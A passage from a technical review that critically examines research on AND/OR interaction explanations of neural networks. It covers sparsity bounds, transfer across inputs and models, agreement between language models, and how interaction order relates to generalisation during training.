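Here $\bar v^{(i)}$ is the average output with i variables visible, on a scale where the fully masked input gives 0 and the intact input gives less than 1. The left side is the difference between the average contribution of one additional variable and that of the next. With ten variables and C = 1, these contributions may differ by up to 0.1, which equals the average contribution when the output rises by 1 in total. The limit is therefore loose, and the researchers report that most inputs satisfy both criteria.

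Their bound on the number of salient interactions is

$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

where ε is the tolerance, which also serves as the threshold for a salient interaction. The letter M now has a different meaning from the maximum order in the 2024 theorem. It is the smallest possible sum of the absolute totals for all orders,

$$M = \min \sum_{k=0}^{n} |A^{(k)}_{\text{AND}}| + |A^{(k)}_{\text{OR}}|,$$

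subject to the condition that the explanation's average output stays within ε of the network's average for every number of visible variables. The cancellation ratio is now a single number for all orders:

$$\eta = \frac{\sum_k |A^{(k)}_{\text{AND}}| + |A^{(k)}_{\text{OR}}|}{\sum_S |I_{\text{AND}}(S)| + |I_{\text{OR}}(S)|}$$

Including the tolerance in the minimum fixes the problem that the bump showed. That function bends by at most 0.014, so it satisfies the smoothness criterion for any C of at least 0.14. But with ε = 0.02, a straight line can replace the bumps in the explanation, so ten single-variable effects are enough and M is close to 1.

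There is no general formula for M, so the researchers drew 10,000 random sequences of averages that meet both criteria for each combination of n, C and ε, and computed M for each sequence. The 95th percentile of M was at most 7.8 in one group of settings and 108.5 in another. One sequence in twenty exceeds the 95th percentile, so these figures don't guarantee a bound on M. They also drew the sequences uniformly, while real networks may produce unusual ones more or less often.

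Zhang and colleagues compare these values of M with the 2^(n+1) possible AND and OR effects. But M measures strength, and must be divided by ηε to give a bound on the number of interactions. For example, if ε = 0.02 and η = 0.376, the average for language models, then M values of 1, 7.8 and 108.5 give bounds of about 133, about 1,040 and more than 14,000 interactions. All three bounds would be small for twenty variables, which have roughly two million possible effects, but only the first would be much use for ten variables, which have 2,048. The researchers actually found fewer than 80 interactions per input on average.

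The formula also requires the explanation's order totals to add up to M, the minimum for any explanation that matches the network within ε. The definitions don't guarantee this. The counting argument limits the number of salient interactions to the actual sum of these totals, divided by ηε, which equals U only if the sum is M. The search that finds the interactions may not reach M, because it minimises a different quantity, the sum of the individual absolute effects.

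### What η leaves unexplained

Zhang and colleagues measured an average η of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks. η was above 0.1 for more than 96.6% of inputs to the language models and more than 86.9% of those to the image networks. For the remaining image inputs, roughly one in eight, the bound is at least two and a half times as large as at the average η.

Calculating η requires the absolute effect of every interaction, and an analyst who has those can count the salient interactions directly. The bound therefore can't be used to predict that a network will have few interactions on a given input. Such a prediction would need a reason, based on how networks are trained or what they are trained to do, why positive and negative effects of the same order don't cancel, and neither paper gives one.

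A fairly large η also doesn't show that a network has learned anything. Suppose the 1,024 outputs for ten variables are independent random numbers. The positive and negative effects cancel only partly, because interactions of the same order share many outputs. For example, they all include v(∅) with the same sign. The totals by order keep about half of the overall strength, which is more than Zhang and colleagues measured in trained networks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because theirs come from a search over AND and OR interactions with a tolerance. But random outputs easily pass the test of η > 0.1, so the averages must be what separates sparse networks from dense ones.

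The theorems establish that the number of interactions above a fixed threshold grows like a power of n, the number of input variables, if the average output rises steadily, the totals for each order stay moderate and not too much cancels. The number of possible interactions, by contrast, doubles with each new variable. For 100 variables and an exponent of 2, the first number is a multiple of 10,000 and the second has 31 digits. The argument doesn't refer to layers or neurons, so it holds for any system that can be run on masked inputs. The published tests all use about ten variables, where this difference is hardest to see.

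The conditions on the averages also take little computation to check. Qihan Ren and colleagues point out that an analyst can estimate each average from a random sample of masks. With 25 variables and 100 masks for each number of visible variables, this takes about 2,500 runs of the network instead of 33 million. This check can show that the output doesn't rise steadily, but it can't estimate η, for the same reason that η was needed.

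### Functions that use many interactions

Qihan Ren and colleagues list four kinds of function that the theorem doesn't cover and that lack sparse interactions: parity, periodic functions, random noise, and an OR over many variables, which turns into a long list of AND effects.

In the parity example, the output is +1 if an odd number of variables is visible and −1 if the number is even. A single variable has the effect 1 − (−1) = 2, and a pair has the effect −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4. Each further variable doubles the size and reverses the sign, so a set S has an effect of size 2^|S|. With ten variables, no interaction is zero. The largest effect is 1,024, which makes the 5% threshold 51.2, and the 386 sets with six or more variables exceed it. Effects of the same order all have the same sign, so they do not cancel each other. The example violates assumption 2 because the average output alternately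 rises and falls as variables are added.

The relative threshold makes parity look simpler than it is. Each five-variable interaction has an effect of 32, sixteen times the difference between the highest and lowest output, but doesn't count as salient.

The researchers also trained a small network to detect whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones. It classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7. Even when p is 9.9, the term n^p in the bound is about eight billion, whereas the input has only 1,024 possible interactions.

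They don't regard parity as typical of classification because they think it involves no inference patterns. This is debatable, since the network learned an exact rule that is short in other notation. If each variable counts as −1 when visible and +1 when masked, the output is minus the product of all ten. Expressing the same rule with AND interactions takes more than a thousand terms, so a lack of sparse interactions doesn't prove a lack of structure.

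For periodic functions, the paper gives the example of the sine of the sum of the variables, but no numbers. The result depends on how far each variable moves the sum. Suppose that each of ten variables adds the same amount a when visible and 0 when masked. The effect of any k of them is then

$$I(S) = \left(2\sin\tfrac{a}{2}\right)^k \sin\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+\pi)}{2}\right)$$

If a is a quarter of a full turn, the outputs cycle through 0, 1, 0, −1. The effects grow with the order, up to a size of 32 for all ten variables, and 758 interactions pass the 5% threshold. If a is 0.1 radians, the output rises smoothly from 0 to 0.84, the effects shrink roughly tenfold with each order, and only the ten single variables are salient. The same formula is therefore sparse or dense depending on the input. Assumption 2 separates the two cases correctly, since the average output oscillates in the first and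 rises in the second.

The smooth case also counts against the researchers' defence of the threshold τ. They argue that most interactions below τ are exactly zero, because a network would need unrealistically precise training for so many outputs to leave a tiny remainder. But the sine function involves no training, and with a = 0.1 it gives every pair an effect of about −0.001.

Of these cases, noise is the most relevant in practice. If each output has an independent random error with the same variance, the error in an interaction has 2^|S| times that variance, because the interaction adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs. If the typical error in an output is 0.05, the typical error in an interaction is 0.07 for one variable, 0.28 for five and 1.6 for ten. With ten input variables and a threshold of 0.1, about 700 of the 1,023 interactions would pass because of noise alone, even though the typical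 error in an output is only half the threshold.

Qihan Ren and colleagues reply that noise violates assumption 1. But when M = 9, that assumption concerns only the interaction among all ten variables, and the averages may well keep rising because averaging removes much of the noise. Their counts come from outputs corrected for noise, so the sparsity they report is a property of the corrected outputs.

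Averaging a network's output over random maskings gives a firmer guarantee. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), which comes from a separate line of work on how explanations change when more of the input becomes visible, studies a smoothed network. This network returns the original network's average output when each visible variable is kept with probability λ and masked otherwise. All k variables in an AND are kept with probability λ^k, and the paper proves that smoothing multiplies every effect of order k by that factor. With λ = 0.5, the effects of pairs shrink to a quarter of their original size, and those of sets of ten variables shrink to less than a thousandth.

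This theorem applies to any function, with no assumption about rising averages or cancellation. For the random function, smoothing with λ = 0.5 reduces the typical effect of an interaction between ten variables from 32 times the size of an output to about 3% of it. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed network, whose outputs differ from the original's. The smoothing itself weakens high-order interactions, regardless of what the original network has learned.

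## Do trained networks use the same few interactions across inputs and models?

The case for calling interactions concepts depends on measurements as well as proofs, and the main measurements come from Zhang's group. Functions with known patterns are a useful starting point because they show whether the method finds those patterns.

### Functions and networks with known patterns

One of the functions that Jie Ren and colleagues use is

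$$y = x_1x_3 + x_3x_4x_5 + x_4x_6$$

where each variable is 0 or 1. When all the variables equal 1, the true patterns are {1, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 6}. The researchers take the same number of top-ranked interactions, here three, and compute the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\Omega_{\text{truth}} \cap \Omega_{\text{top}}|}{|\Omega_{\text{truth}} \cup \Omega_{\text{top}}|}$$

A method that finds two of the three patterns and returns one wrong one scores 2/4 = 0.5, because the denominator includes both the missed pattern and the wrong one. The table gives the average scores.

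| Tested on | AND interaction | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | Shapley-Taylor, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of products | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Functions from the group's work on baselines | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Five-layer network trained on And-Or rules | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| The same design with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

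The Shapley interaction index finds all three patterns in the function above. It would do worse on x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₄, because it would assign half of each product to variable 1 alone. Variable 1 would then score 1.5 and rank above the three real patterns, which score 1 each.

The axioms guarantee the perfect scores on functions, so only the results on networks test the method. In those tests, the researchers set the number of patterns the method returns, so the results don't show whether a threshold such as 5% would select the right number. The rules are also made up of the same kind of patterns the method looks for. A rule as simple as "at least three of the ten variables are visible" has 968 non-zero AND interactions, so a network that learned it perfectly would not appear to use a short list of interactions.

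### How many interactions do real networks use?

Zhang and colleagues counted salient interactions in four image networks, in language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and in PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional shapes. The average number per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models. Each image or text had ten parts, which gives 2,048 possible AND and OR effects, and each shape had nine, which gives 1,024.

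Earlier counts were similar. Jie Ren and colleagues needed 10 to 100 interactions to approximate the output of most networks they tested, and Li and Zhang found about 20 to 80 salient ones per input. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) reports that most effects are close to zero in five-layer networks trained on the income and TV news data. Whether these counts are small depends on how many sets are possible. Nine motorbike parts form 512 sets, so 80 salient sets would be about 16% of them.

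A short list is useful only if it can stand in for the network. To test this, Zhang and colleagues keep the 100 strongest effects for each input and add a constant that removes the average error. They then compare the rebuilt outputs ĥ with the real ones on all masked samples:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \sum_{T \subseteq N} \big(v(x_T) - \hat h(x_T)\big)^2}{\sum_x \sum_{T \subseteq N} \big(v(x_T) - \bar v(x)\big)^2}$$

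Here $\bar v(x)$ is the average output over all masked versions of the input x. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and a list that predicted only this average would score 0. Across the models, R² was 0.997 ± 0.002. The unexplained 0.3% of variance corresponds to a typical error of about 5% of the outputs' standard deviation.

The fit is closest on the samples that R² weights most, which may not be the ones readers care about most. With ten variables, 672 of the 1,024 masked samples have four, five or six visible variables, and only 11 have nine or more. R² therefore depends mainly on inputs with about half their variables masked. The R² formula also adds up the errors for all inputs before dividing, so the result is dominated by inputs whose output changes a lot under masking.

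The counts stayed fairly stable from the smallest language model to the largest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sparsity is an organising principle of what a network learns, not a by-product of its size. But the counts could also be stable because the procedure largely determines them. It uses ten phrases per prompt, the same rule for the tolerance and the same search for a short list for every language model.

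### What would an untrained network score?

Counting the salient interactions in an untrained network or an arbitrary function could help decide between these explanations. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and Zhang report this control.

Random outputs would almost certainly fail the R² test. If an analyst described 1,024 independent random outputs with 1,024 uncorrelated patterns, the 100 strongest patterns would account for about 43% of the variance. AND and OR interactions are correlated, so the exact figure would differ, but no choice of 100 effects could bring R² close to 1.

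An untrained network is a harder comparison because its outputs are not random. If its weights are small, it may respond almost linearly to its inputs. A few single-variable effects would then describe it well, even though it had learned nothing. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who followed an image network from the start of training. Its medium- and high-order interactions first weakened while low-order ones grew stronger, which suggests instead that the untrained network was less sparse. But they rescaled the strengths at each stage and do not say how many interactions were salient at the beginning.

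### Do the same interactions recur in other inputs?

Li and Zhang consider transferability more important than sparsity because they would not expect a mere transformation of the output to yield the same sets of variables repeatedly. Qihan Ren and colleagues cite Li and Zhang's experiments as evidence for transferability.

The test builds a dictionary of common interactions. For each input x in a category, such as motorbikes, the researchers find the set Ω_x of salient interactions. They then count how often each interaction is salient and put the k most frequent into the dictionary D_k. The score is the average share of an input's salient interactions that the dictionary contains:

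$$\rho(k) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|D_k \cap \Omega_x|}{|\Omega_x|}\right]$$

When the threshold for salience was 10% of the largest effect, dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions. At the usual 5% threshold, the same coverage required 40 to 150 interactions.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026. For a network trained to detect eyeglasses, a dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in 50 photographs of faces from CelebA. For PointNet and 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, the figure was 68.7%.

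These results are well above chance. If each input had 40 salient interactions drawn at random from the 1,024 possible effects, the 100 most frequent would cover only about 20% of them. But that comparison treats all sets as equally likely to be salient, when small sets are more likely to be. Nine variables have only 90 AND and OR effects of order one or two, so a dictionary of 100 could hold them all. If the networks share only this tendency towards small sets, such a dictionary could cover much of every list without containing anything specific to faces or motorbikes. A comparison with random sets of the same orders would show how much of the coverage comes from set size. Building the dictionary from some inputs and testing it on others would also help, but neither paper mentions doing this.

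A category can also contain several patterns that have little in common. Li and Zhang trained networks on finished games of tic-tac-toe to detect whether player X had won. X can win along eight lines, and a win along the middle row does not depend on the interactions behind a win along the right-hand column. They therefore split the wins into eight subcategories and tested the dictionary on boards with X in all three squares of the middle row. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing the patterns in advance, and nobody could divide photographs of dogs in the same way without first deciding which patterns the network uses.

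### Does an interaction always push in the same direction?

A recurring interaction might still raise the score on one input and lower it on the next. Li and Zhang therefore count the inputs in a category on which an interaction S has a salient positive effect, m⁺, and those on which it has a salient negative effect, m⁻. Its consistency is

$$\beta(S) = \frac{\max(m^+, m^-)}{m^+ + m^-}$$

The lowest possible value is 0.5, when the two signs are equally common. The researchers then average β over all interactions and give more weight to frequent ones. With their weights, the average is simply the share of all salient effects that have the more common sign for their set:

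$$\bar\beta = \frac{\sum_S \max(m_S^+, m_S^-)}{\sum_S (m_S^+ + m_S^-)}$$

It was usually above 0.8. In the illustrated motorbike examples, the light, front wheel and middle frame together raised the score on all five objects, while the handle, front wheel and front frame together usually lowered it.

Random signs would average more than 0.5, because one sign is usually more common by chance. An interaction that is salient on only one input always scores 1, and one that is salient on three would average 0.75 if its signs were random. With 50 inputs, that average falls to about 0.56, so chance can't explain a high score for interactions that are salient on many inputs.

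The name "discrimination power" overstates what this measure captures, because it uses only inputs from one category. An interaction between the left eye and the nose might raise the score for "eyeglasses" on every face, with or without glasses. It would then get a perfect β without helping to tell the two groups apart.

### Inputs without matching parts

Both the dictionary and the sign test need variables that correspond across inputs. Each column in a table of numbers already has the same meaning in every row, but someone has to mark the matching parts in images. Li and Zhang marked parts such as the nose, chin and left cheek in 50 faces, parts such as the head, wing and tail in 20 photographs of birds, and parts of 100 handwritten threes.

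Natural scenes are harder to compare because the top-left block of a fixed grid may show sky in one photograph and a face in another, so an interaction between the same two blocks has no constant meaning. Li and Zhang automatically divided each face into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The interactions were still sparse, and some corresponded to "two eyes" or "half face". They say that these interactions also transferred between photographs, but they base this on visual examples and give no dictionary score. Without labels that match parts across photographs, someone still has to judge whether two groups of pixels show the same part.

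Free text has the same problem, since the fourth word of one sentence has no counterpart in another. Words could be matched by spelling, but the meaning of a pair depends on the rest of the sentence. Li and Zhang explained a sentiment classifier's score for "It is not too fast and not too slow", and found that the two occurrences of {not, too} had effects of 6.49 and 4.87 towards a positive verdict. In "the plot is not too good", the pair should ideally have the opposite sign. A sign test that treated every {not, too} as the same interaction would count this sensible change of sign as inconsistency.

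The evidence for transfer across inputs therefore comes mostly from tables and from objects with labelled parts. Li and Zhang also give examples from OPT-1.3B, a language model. In a sentence about diabetes, the interaction between "body" and "stores" had an effect of 3.08 towards the correct next word. Such examples make it plausible that the interactions represent phrases, but they don't measure how often the same phrase matters in other inputs.

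### Do different networks use the same interactions?

Two networks can process the same input with the same variables, so comparing them does not require any matching of parts. For networks v₁ and v₂, Li and Zhang measure the share of v₁'s salient interactions that are also salient in v₂:

$$\gamma = \frac{|\Omega^{v_1}_x \cap \Omega^{v_2}_x|}{|\Omega^{v_1}_x|}$$

When v₂'s threshold stays at 5% of its largest effect and v₁'s rises from 5% to 30%, the overlap rises from about 0.5 to 0.95, so the strongest interactions in one network are nearly always salient in the other. The networks in the table are image classifiers of two designs, VGG-13 and VGG-16, trained to distinguish a handwritten 3 from other digits. Adversarial training means training on inputs altered to cause mistakes.

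| Threshold for v₁ | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, normal training | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| VGG-13, adversarial training | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, normal training | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When the 5% threshold is applied to both networks, about four in ten of one normally trained network's salient interactions are not salient in the other. This is a large share for an easy task on which both designs reached 100% accuracy. If every salient interaction is a concept, two networks of the same design can solve the same problem with noticeably different concepts.

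For comparison, the researchers drew random sets of interactions of the same sizes and found an overlap of less than 0.05. This baseline adds little information, because the expected overlap is the share of all possible interactions that are salient in v₂, which is low whenever interactions are sparse. A baseline that accounted for the order of interactions would be higher. If 40 interactions for each network were drawn at random from the 129 sets of up to three variables that nine parts can form, the overlap would be about 0.31, still well below the overlaps in the table.

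The measure γ ignores both the size and the sign of the effects. Jie Ren and colleagues take size into account with a version of the Jaccard similarity, which they apply to networks that differ only in their initial parameters:

$$J = \frac{\sum_{S \subseteq N} \min(|I(S)|, |I'(S)|)}{\sum_{S \subseteq N} \max(|I(S)|, |I'(S)|)}$$

| Network | Training | TV news | Income | Bicycle hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
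| Two layers | normal | 0.60 | 0.49 | – |
| Two layers | adversarial | 0.61 | 0.63 | – |
| Five layers | normal | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Five layers | adversarial | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Five layers with skip connections | normal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Five layers with skip connections | adversarial | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If two networks have the same total interaction strength, a similarity of 0.25 means they share about 40% of it. The result is less favourable than γ partly because the sums include all the weak effects, which are the most likely to differ, and partly because it reflects differences in the size of effects, which γ does not measure. For example, {front wheel, light} may be salient in two networks that depend on it to very different degrees.

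Adversarial training made the networks more similar in every case in this table, and made the interactions sparser on the TV news data. The similarity between networks therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

### Agreement between language models

Comparisons between language models use both AND and OR interactions, so the search that splits each output between the two kinds can itself create differences. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, extracted interactions twice from the same sentence and the same BERT model (an early language model), changing only the starting values of the search. The 100 strongest interactions from the two runs overlapped by just 21%.

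Chen and colleagues attribute this to two local minima, solutions that no small adjustment can improve. But the search minimises a convex quantity, so every local minimum has the smallest possible total. The runs must have differed either because several splits were equally good or because a search stopped too early. Either way, the two lists of "concepts" described the same network on the same input.

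Their remedy is to explain several networks together and look for interactions that are strong in all of them. They call an interaction generalizable if it is salient in every network compared, and they measure the share of each network's salient interactions that are generalizable. They argue that shared interactions are more faithful because those found in only one network may come from overfitting. This preference is sensible, but the method favors explanations that agree across networks, as the joint search for pruned networks does. It would also be less likely to report a real pattern that only one network had learned.

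Zhang and colleagues used this approach to compare Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. They counted an AND interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. Interactions of orders one and two were shared most. They drew no strong conclusion about orders eight to ten because so few of those interactions were salient.

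Models may agree more on simple interactions partly by chance, because there are fewer of them to choose from. Ten words form only 10 sets of order one but 252 of order five. If two models each picked five single words at random, half of their picks would match on average. If each picked 20 five-word sets at random, only 8% would. Testing whether simple interactions are especially universal therefore requires comparing the agreement at each order with the agreement expected by chance at that order.

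Lou and colleagues extended the comparison to 16 open models, from BERT to Qwen3-8B, using 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. They applied the same definition to OR interactions and ran the search separately for each model. Depending on the model, they found an average of 2 to 22 shared interactions per prediction and 58 to 78 that were not shared. Shared interactions were usually stronger and involved fewer words.

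The researchers regard the non-shared interactions as noise-like patterns specific to one model. The experiment with BERT suggests that some of these interactions may come from the search instead. Extracting interactions twice from each model would show how much two lists from the same model differ.

To measure how much the shared interactions contribute, Lou and colleagues add up their effects to get v_shared, add up the others to get v_non, and average the ratio

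$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|v_{\text{shared}}|}{|v_{\text{shared}}| + |v_{\text{non}}|}\right]$$

Among the more advanced models, κ ranged from 60.99% to 77.46%. The researchers conclude that more than two thirds of these models' prediction scores come from shared interactions, but 60.99% is less than two thirds.

More importantly, κ compares totals after positive and negative effects have cancelled. Suppose the shared effects add up to 6, and the others are +10 and −8. Then κ is 6/(6 + 2) = 75%, although the shared effects make up only a quarter of the total strength. Two models with a κ of 75% may therefore process the prompt quite differently.

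Lou and colleagues also found that non-shared effects cancel each other out more than shared ones, and they treat this as a sign that the non-shared effects are noise. But longer lists of effects cancel more by chance. If all effects had the same size and random signs, about 25% of their total strength would remain after cancellation for ten effects, and about 10% for seventy. The comparison should therefore use lists of equal length.

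Earlier models such as BERT, RoBERTa and Falcon-7B had lower κ values, which the researchers take as a sign that models converge as they improve. BERT and RoBERTa are weak evidence because they were trained to fill in missing words, not to predict the next one, so Falcon-7B is a fairer comparison. The choice of predictions also makes agreement more likely, since the researchers explain whichever next token the two models jointly rank highest. They acknowledge that they tested no large or closed frontier models.

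### When the tests fail

A test of learning should give poor results when there is nothing to learn. Transfer and sign consistency meet this requirement, since both fell when Li and Zhang corrupted the labels or the wireless signals. The networks trained on corrupted data are the closest available substitute for an untrained control, but Li and Zhang do not report whether those networks also had more salient interactions, so the interactions might have stayed sparse.

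Interactions can also change when someone alters the input to a well-trained network. Li and Zhang perturbed handwritten digits by up to a quarter of the brightness range, choosing the changes to mislead the network. They measured how sensitive the effects of each order were relative to their strength:

| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.81 | 0.94 | 2.45 | 3.46 | 9.90 | 14.89 |

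High-order interactions were far less stable. We may therefore learn little about an altered copy of a digit from an explanation of the original, particularly if the explanation relies on sets of five or six parts.

The recoloured photographs of birds show a different weakness. A network that simply added up the colours of individual patches would pass all four of Li and Zhang's tests without having learned what a bird looks like. Its list of effects would be short, the same effects would recur in other photographs and in other networks trained on the same images, and blue patches would always push towards "bird". Only an additional measure, the share of interaction strength that belongs to sets of several variables, detected the shortcut.

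## What can interactions explain about how well a network generalises?

A network generalises well if it performs nearly as well on new inputs as on the examples it was trained on. If it does much worse, it has overfitted, meaning it has learned details of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Researchers often say that networks learn simple patterns first and overfit by learning complex ones. That claim is hard to test without a definition of a pattern, because researchers can't count simple and complex patterns until they define them.

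An analyst can list the interactions a network uses on an input, sort them by order (the number of variables each one involves) and repeat this at every stage of training. Zhou and colleagues therefore use order as their measure of complexity, so an interaction between two patches is simple and one between eight is complex. An interaction's order depends on how the analyst divides the input into variables, so orders are comparable only between explanations that use the same variables.

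### Testing whether an interaction generalises

Zhou and colleagues compared the interactions a network used on training and test inputs. For each category, they averaged every interaction's effect over the training examples and again over the test examples, then measured how similar the two sets of averages were at each order. The averages were more similar for low-order interactions than for high-order ones. But high-order effects vary more from input to input, so their averages would differ more between any two sets of inputs, even if the network processed both in the same way.

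For text, this method would require an analyst to search many test sentences for the same phrase, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, consider too expensive. They instead train a second network, here called the reference network, on the held-out data. Both networks then process the same input. If the first network has a salient interaction S with effect I(S), and the reference network gives the same set the effect I′(S), the interaction counts as generalisable when

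$$|I'(S)| > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad I(S)\, I'(S) > 0$$

where τ is the threshold for salience. The second condition requires both effects to have the same sign. In their example, a network that classifies birds combines red features with a long beak to recognise a flamingo. If a network trained on other photographs also relies on that combination, the pattern probably belongs to flamingos and not to one set of pictures.

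Zhang and colleagues applied this test to VGG-16, an image classifier, using Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. They split the training photographs in half and trained one network on each half. More than 70% of the strength of first-order interactions was generalisable, compared with 32.75% for sixth-order interactions. Across all orders, the share was 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones.

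A classifier can work well despite these low shares because positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose the positive effects on a photograph add up to 10 and the negative ones to −8, for a total of 2. The generalisable effects then add up to 4.27 − 2.53 = 1.74, or 87% of the total, because most of the other effects cancel out. The larger generalisable share among positive effects is also unsurprising, since the explained output is normally the score of the correct category, and training pushes both networks to raise that score.

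As with the language models, chance could explain part of the fall in the pass rate as order increases. If eight of the ten single patches have salient positive effects in the reference network, a random positive single-patch effect would pass the test 80% of the time. If 20 of the 210 sets of order six are salient and their signs are random, the pass rate would be about 5%. The 32.75% at order six could therefore be stronger evidence of shared learning than the 70% at order one, and it does suggest that high-order interactions are not all noise.

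Failing the test doesn't prove that an interaction is overfitted, either, because Jie Ren and colleagues found that networks that differ only in their initial parameters learn many different interactions. Training a third network on the same half of the photographs as the first, but from different initial parameters, would show how much of the difference comes from the data. The test also wouldn't rule out a shortcut like the colours in Li and Zhang's bird photographs, because networks trained on either half would learn it.

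*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) reports that generalisable interactions become steadily rarer as the order rises, but non-generalisable ones are most common at medium orders and rare at both extremes. Most possible sets of input variables are of medium order, which by itself would produce a similar distribution. A network's overfitted patterns may therefore mostly be of medium order, even if interactions of the highest orders are the least likely to generalise.

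### How the mix of orders changes during training

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang and Lin, 2024) divides training into two phases. In the first, medium- and high-order interactions weaken and the network comes to rely mainly on low-order ones. In the second, the network learns interactions of gradually increasing order.

Zhang and colleagues observed the same sequence when they trained a VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet for 256 epochs (passes through the training data). They measured its interactions on 200 validation photographs, one from each category. In a separate comparison, most of the interaction strength was in orders one and two after eight epochs. Medium and high orders strengthened again as the network began to overfit. Since these strengths are relative, low orders could gain share in the first phase just because the others shrink.

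A plausible explanation for the first phase is that an untrained network's random parameters make its outputs irregular, which produces large high-order effects because noise grows with order. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* treats this phase as the removal of chaotic initial interactions, and its formula for the strength of interactions of each order reproduced both phases seen in real networks. The paper suggests using the second phase to monitor overfitting on individual examples, so that engineers could remove overfitted examples from training or stop training early on hard ones.

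He and colleagues describe three phases because they split the growth of complex interactions into two. At first the test loss, a measure of error on new data, keeps falling, but more and more slowly. Later the gap between training and test loss widens, and the test loss may rise. They call non-generalisable interactions the "direct cause" of this gap. Their evidence is that the number of interactions and the average share that generalises change along with the gap, which doesn't show which causes which. The gap and the non-generalisable interactions are also closely related by definition. A network that memorises its training examples will acquire patterns that a network trained on other examples lacks, and those patterns count as non-generalisable.

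Zhou and colleagues also compared networks of the same design that had overfitted to different degrees. The more overfitted networks had stronger high-order interactions and learned low-order ones more slowly. They found that networks learning a high-order interaction often first represent it wrongly as a mixture of low-order ones.

### Why high-order interactions might be harder to learn

In *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical reason why networks learn low-order interactions first. They argue that small variations in the data disturb high-order interactions more, which makes those interactions less reliable evidence for a category.

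They start by writing an interaction as a Taylor series, a sum of products of the variables in S. They set each variable's baseline value at a fixed distance τ from its actual value, in the direction of its average. (This τ is a distance, not the salience threshold.) Then they add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every variable, as a rough stand-in for changes such as an object rotating or deforming. In the simplest product, each variable appears once. Up to a sign that makes no difference, the noise turns it into

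$$J = \prod_{i \in S} \left(1 + \frac{\epsilon_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where ε_i is the noise in variable i. Without noise, J equals 1. With noise its average is still 1, and because the noise terms are independent, the average of J² is a product of identical factors. Subtracting 1 gives the variance:

$$\text{Var}(J) = \left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)^{|S|} - 1$$

The variance grows exponentially with the order |S|, but how much this matters depends on the noise:

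| Noise σ/τ | Order 1 | Order 5 | Order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.05 | 8.31 |

When the noise is small compared with τ, the variance is roughly proportional to the order, and exponential growth becomes noticeable only when the noise is large. The formula also assumes that the noise in each variable is independent. If noise shifts both variables of a pair equally towards or away from their baselines, the variance of J is twice what the formula gives, while shifts in opposite directions make it almost zero. Rotating an object changes many patches at once, so real variations could fall anywhere between these cases.

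A full interaction is a weighted sum of many such products, including ones with higher powers. Liu and colleagues describe the weights as "usually chaotic" and conclude, without proof, that one can "roughly consider" the variance of the whole interaction to grow exponentially as well.

To get from instability to difficulty, they rewrite the network as a linear function of its interactions:

$$v(x') \approx \sum_{S \in \Omega} U_S\, C_S(x')$$

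Here Ω is the set of salient interactions, x′ is a changed version of the input x, and U_S is the effect of S on x. C_S is the AND trigger, which can now take values other than 0 and 1 when noise changes the variables. The researchers assume that inputs in the same category share most of their salient interactions. Learning then resembles linear regression, with the triggers as predictors. The less a trigger fluctuates within a category, the easier it is to learn from.

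The comparison with regression is reasonable, since random error in a predictor does shrink its fitted coefficient. But the argument only makes the order of learning plausible and doesn't derive it, because it is based on how stable an existing network's interactions are, not on how the network's parameters change during training.

The experiments support the overall pattern. When Liu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the inputs of image classifiers and networks for tabular data, the variance of the interactions rose roughly exponentially with order. If τ was much larger than 0.02, the formula for J predicts a much slower rise, and most of the measured growth must come from the weights and higher powers. At each stage of training, low-order interactions were usually more consistent within a category than high-order ones, and they approached their final values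 sooner.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and changes of prompt

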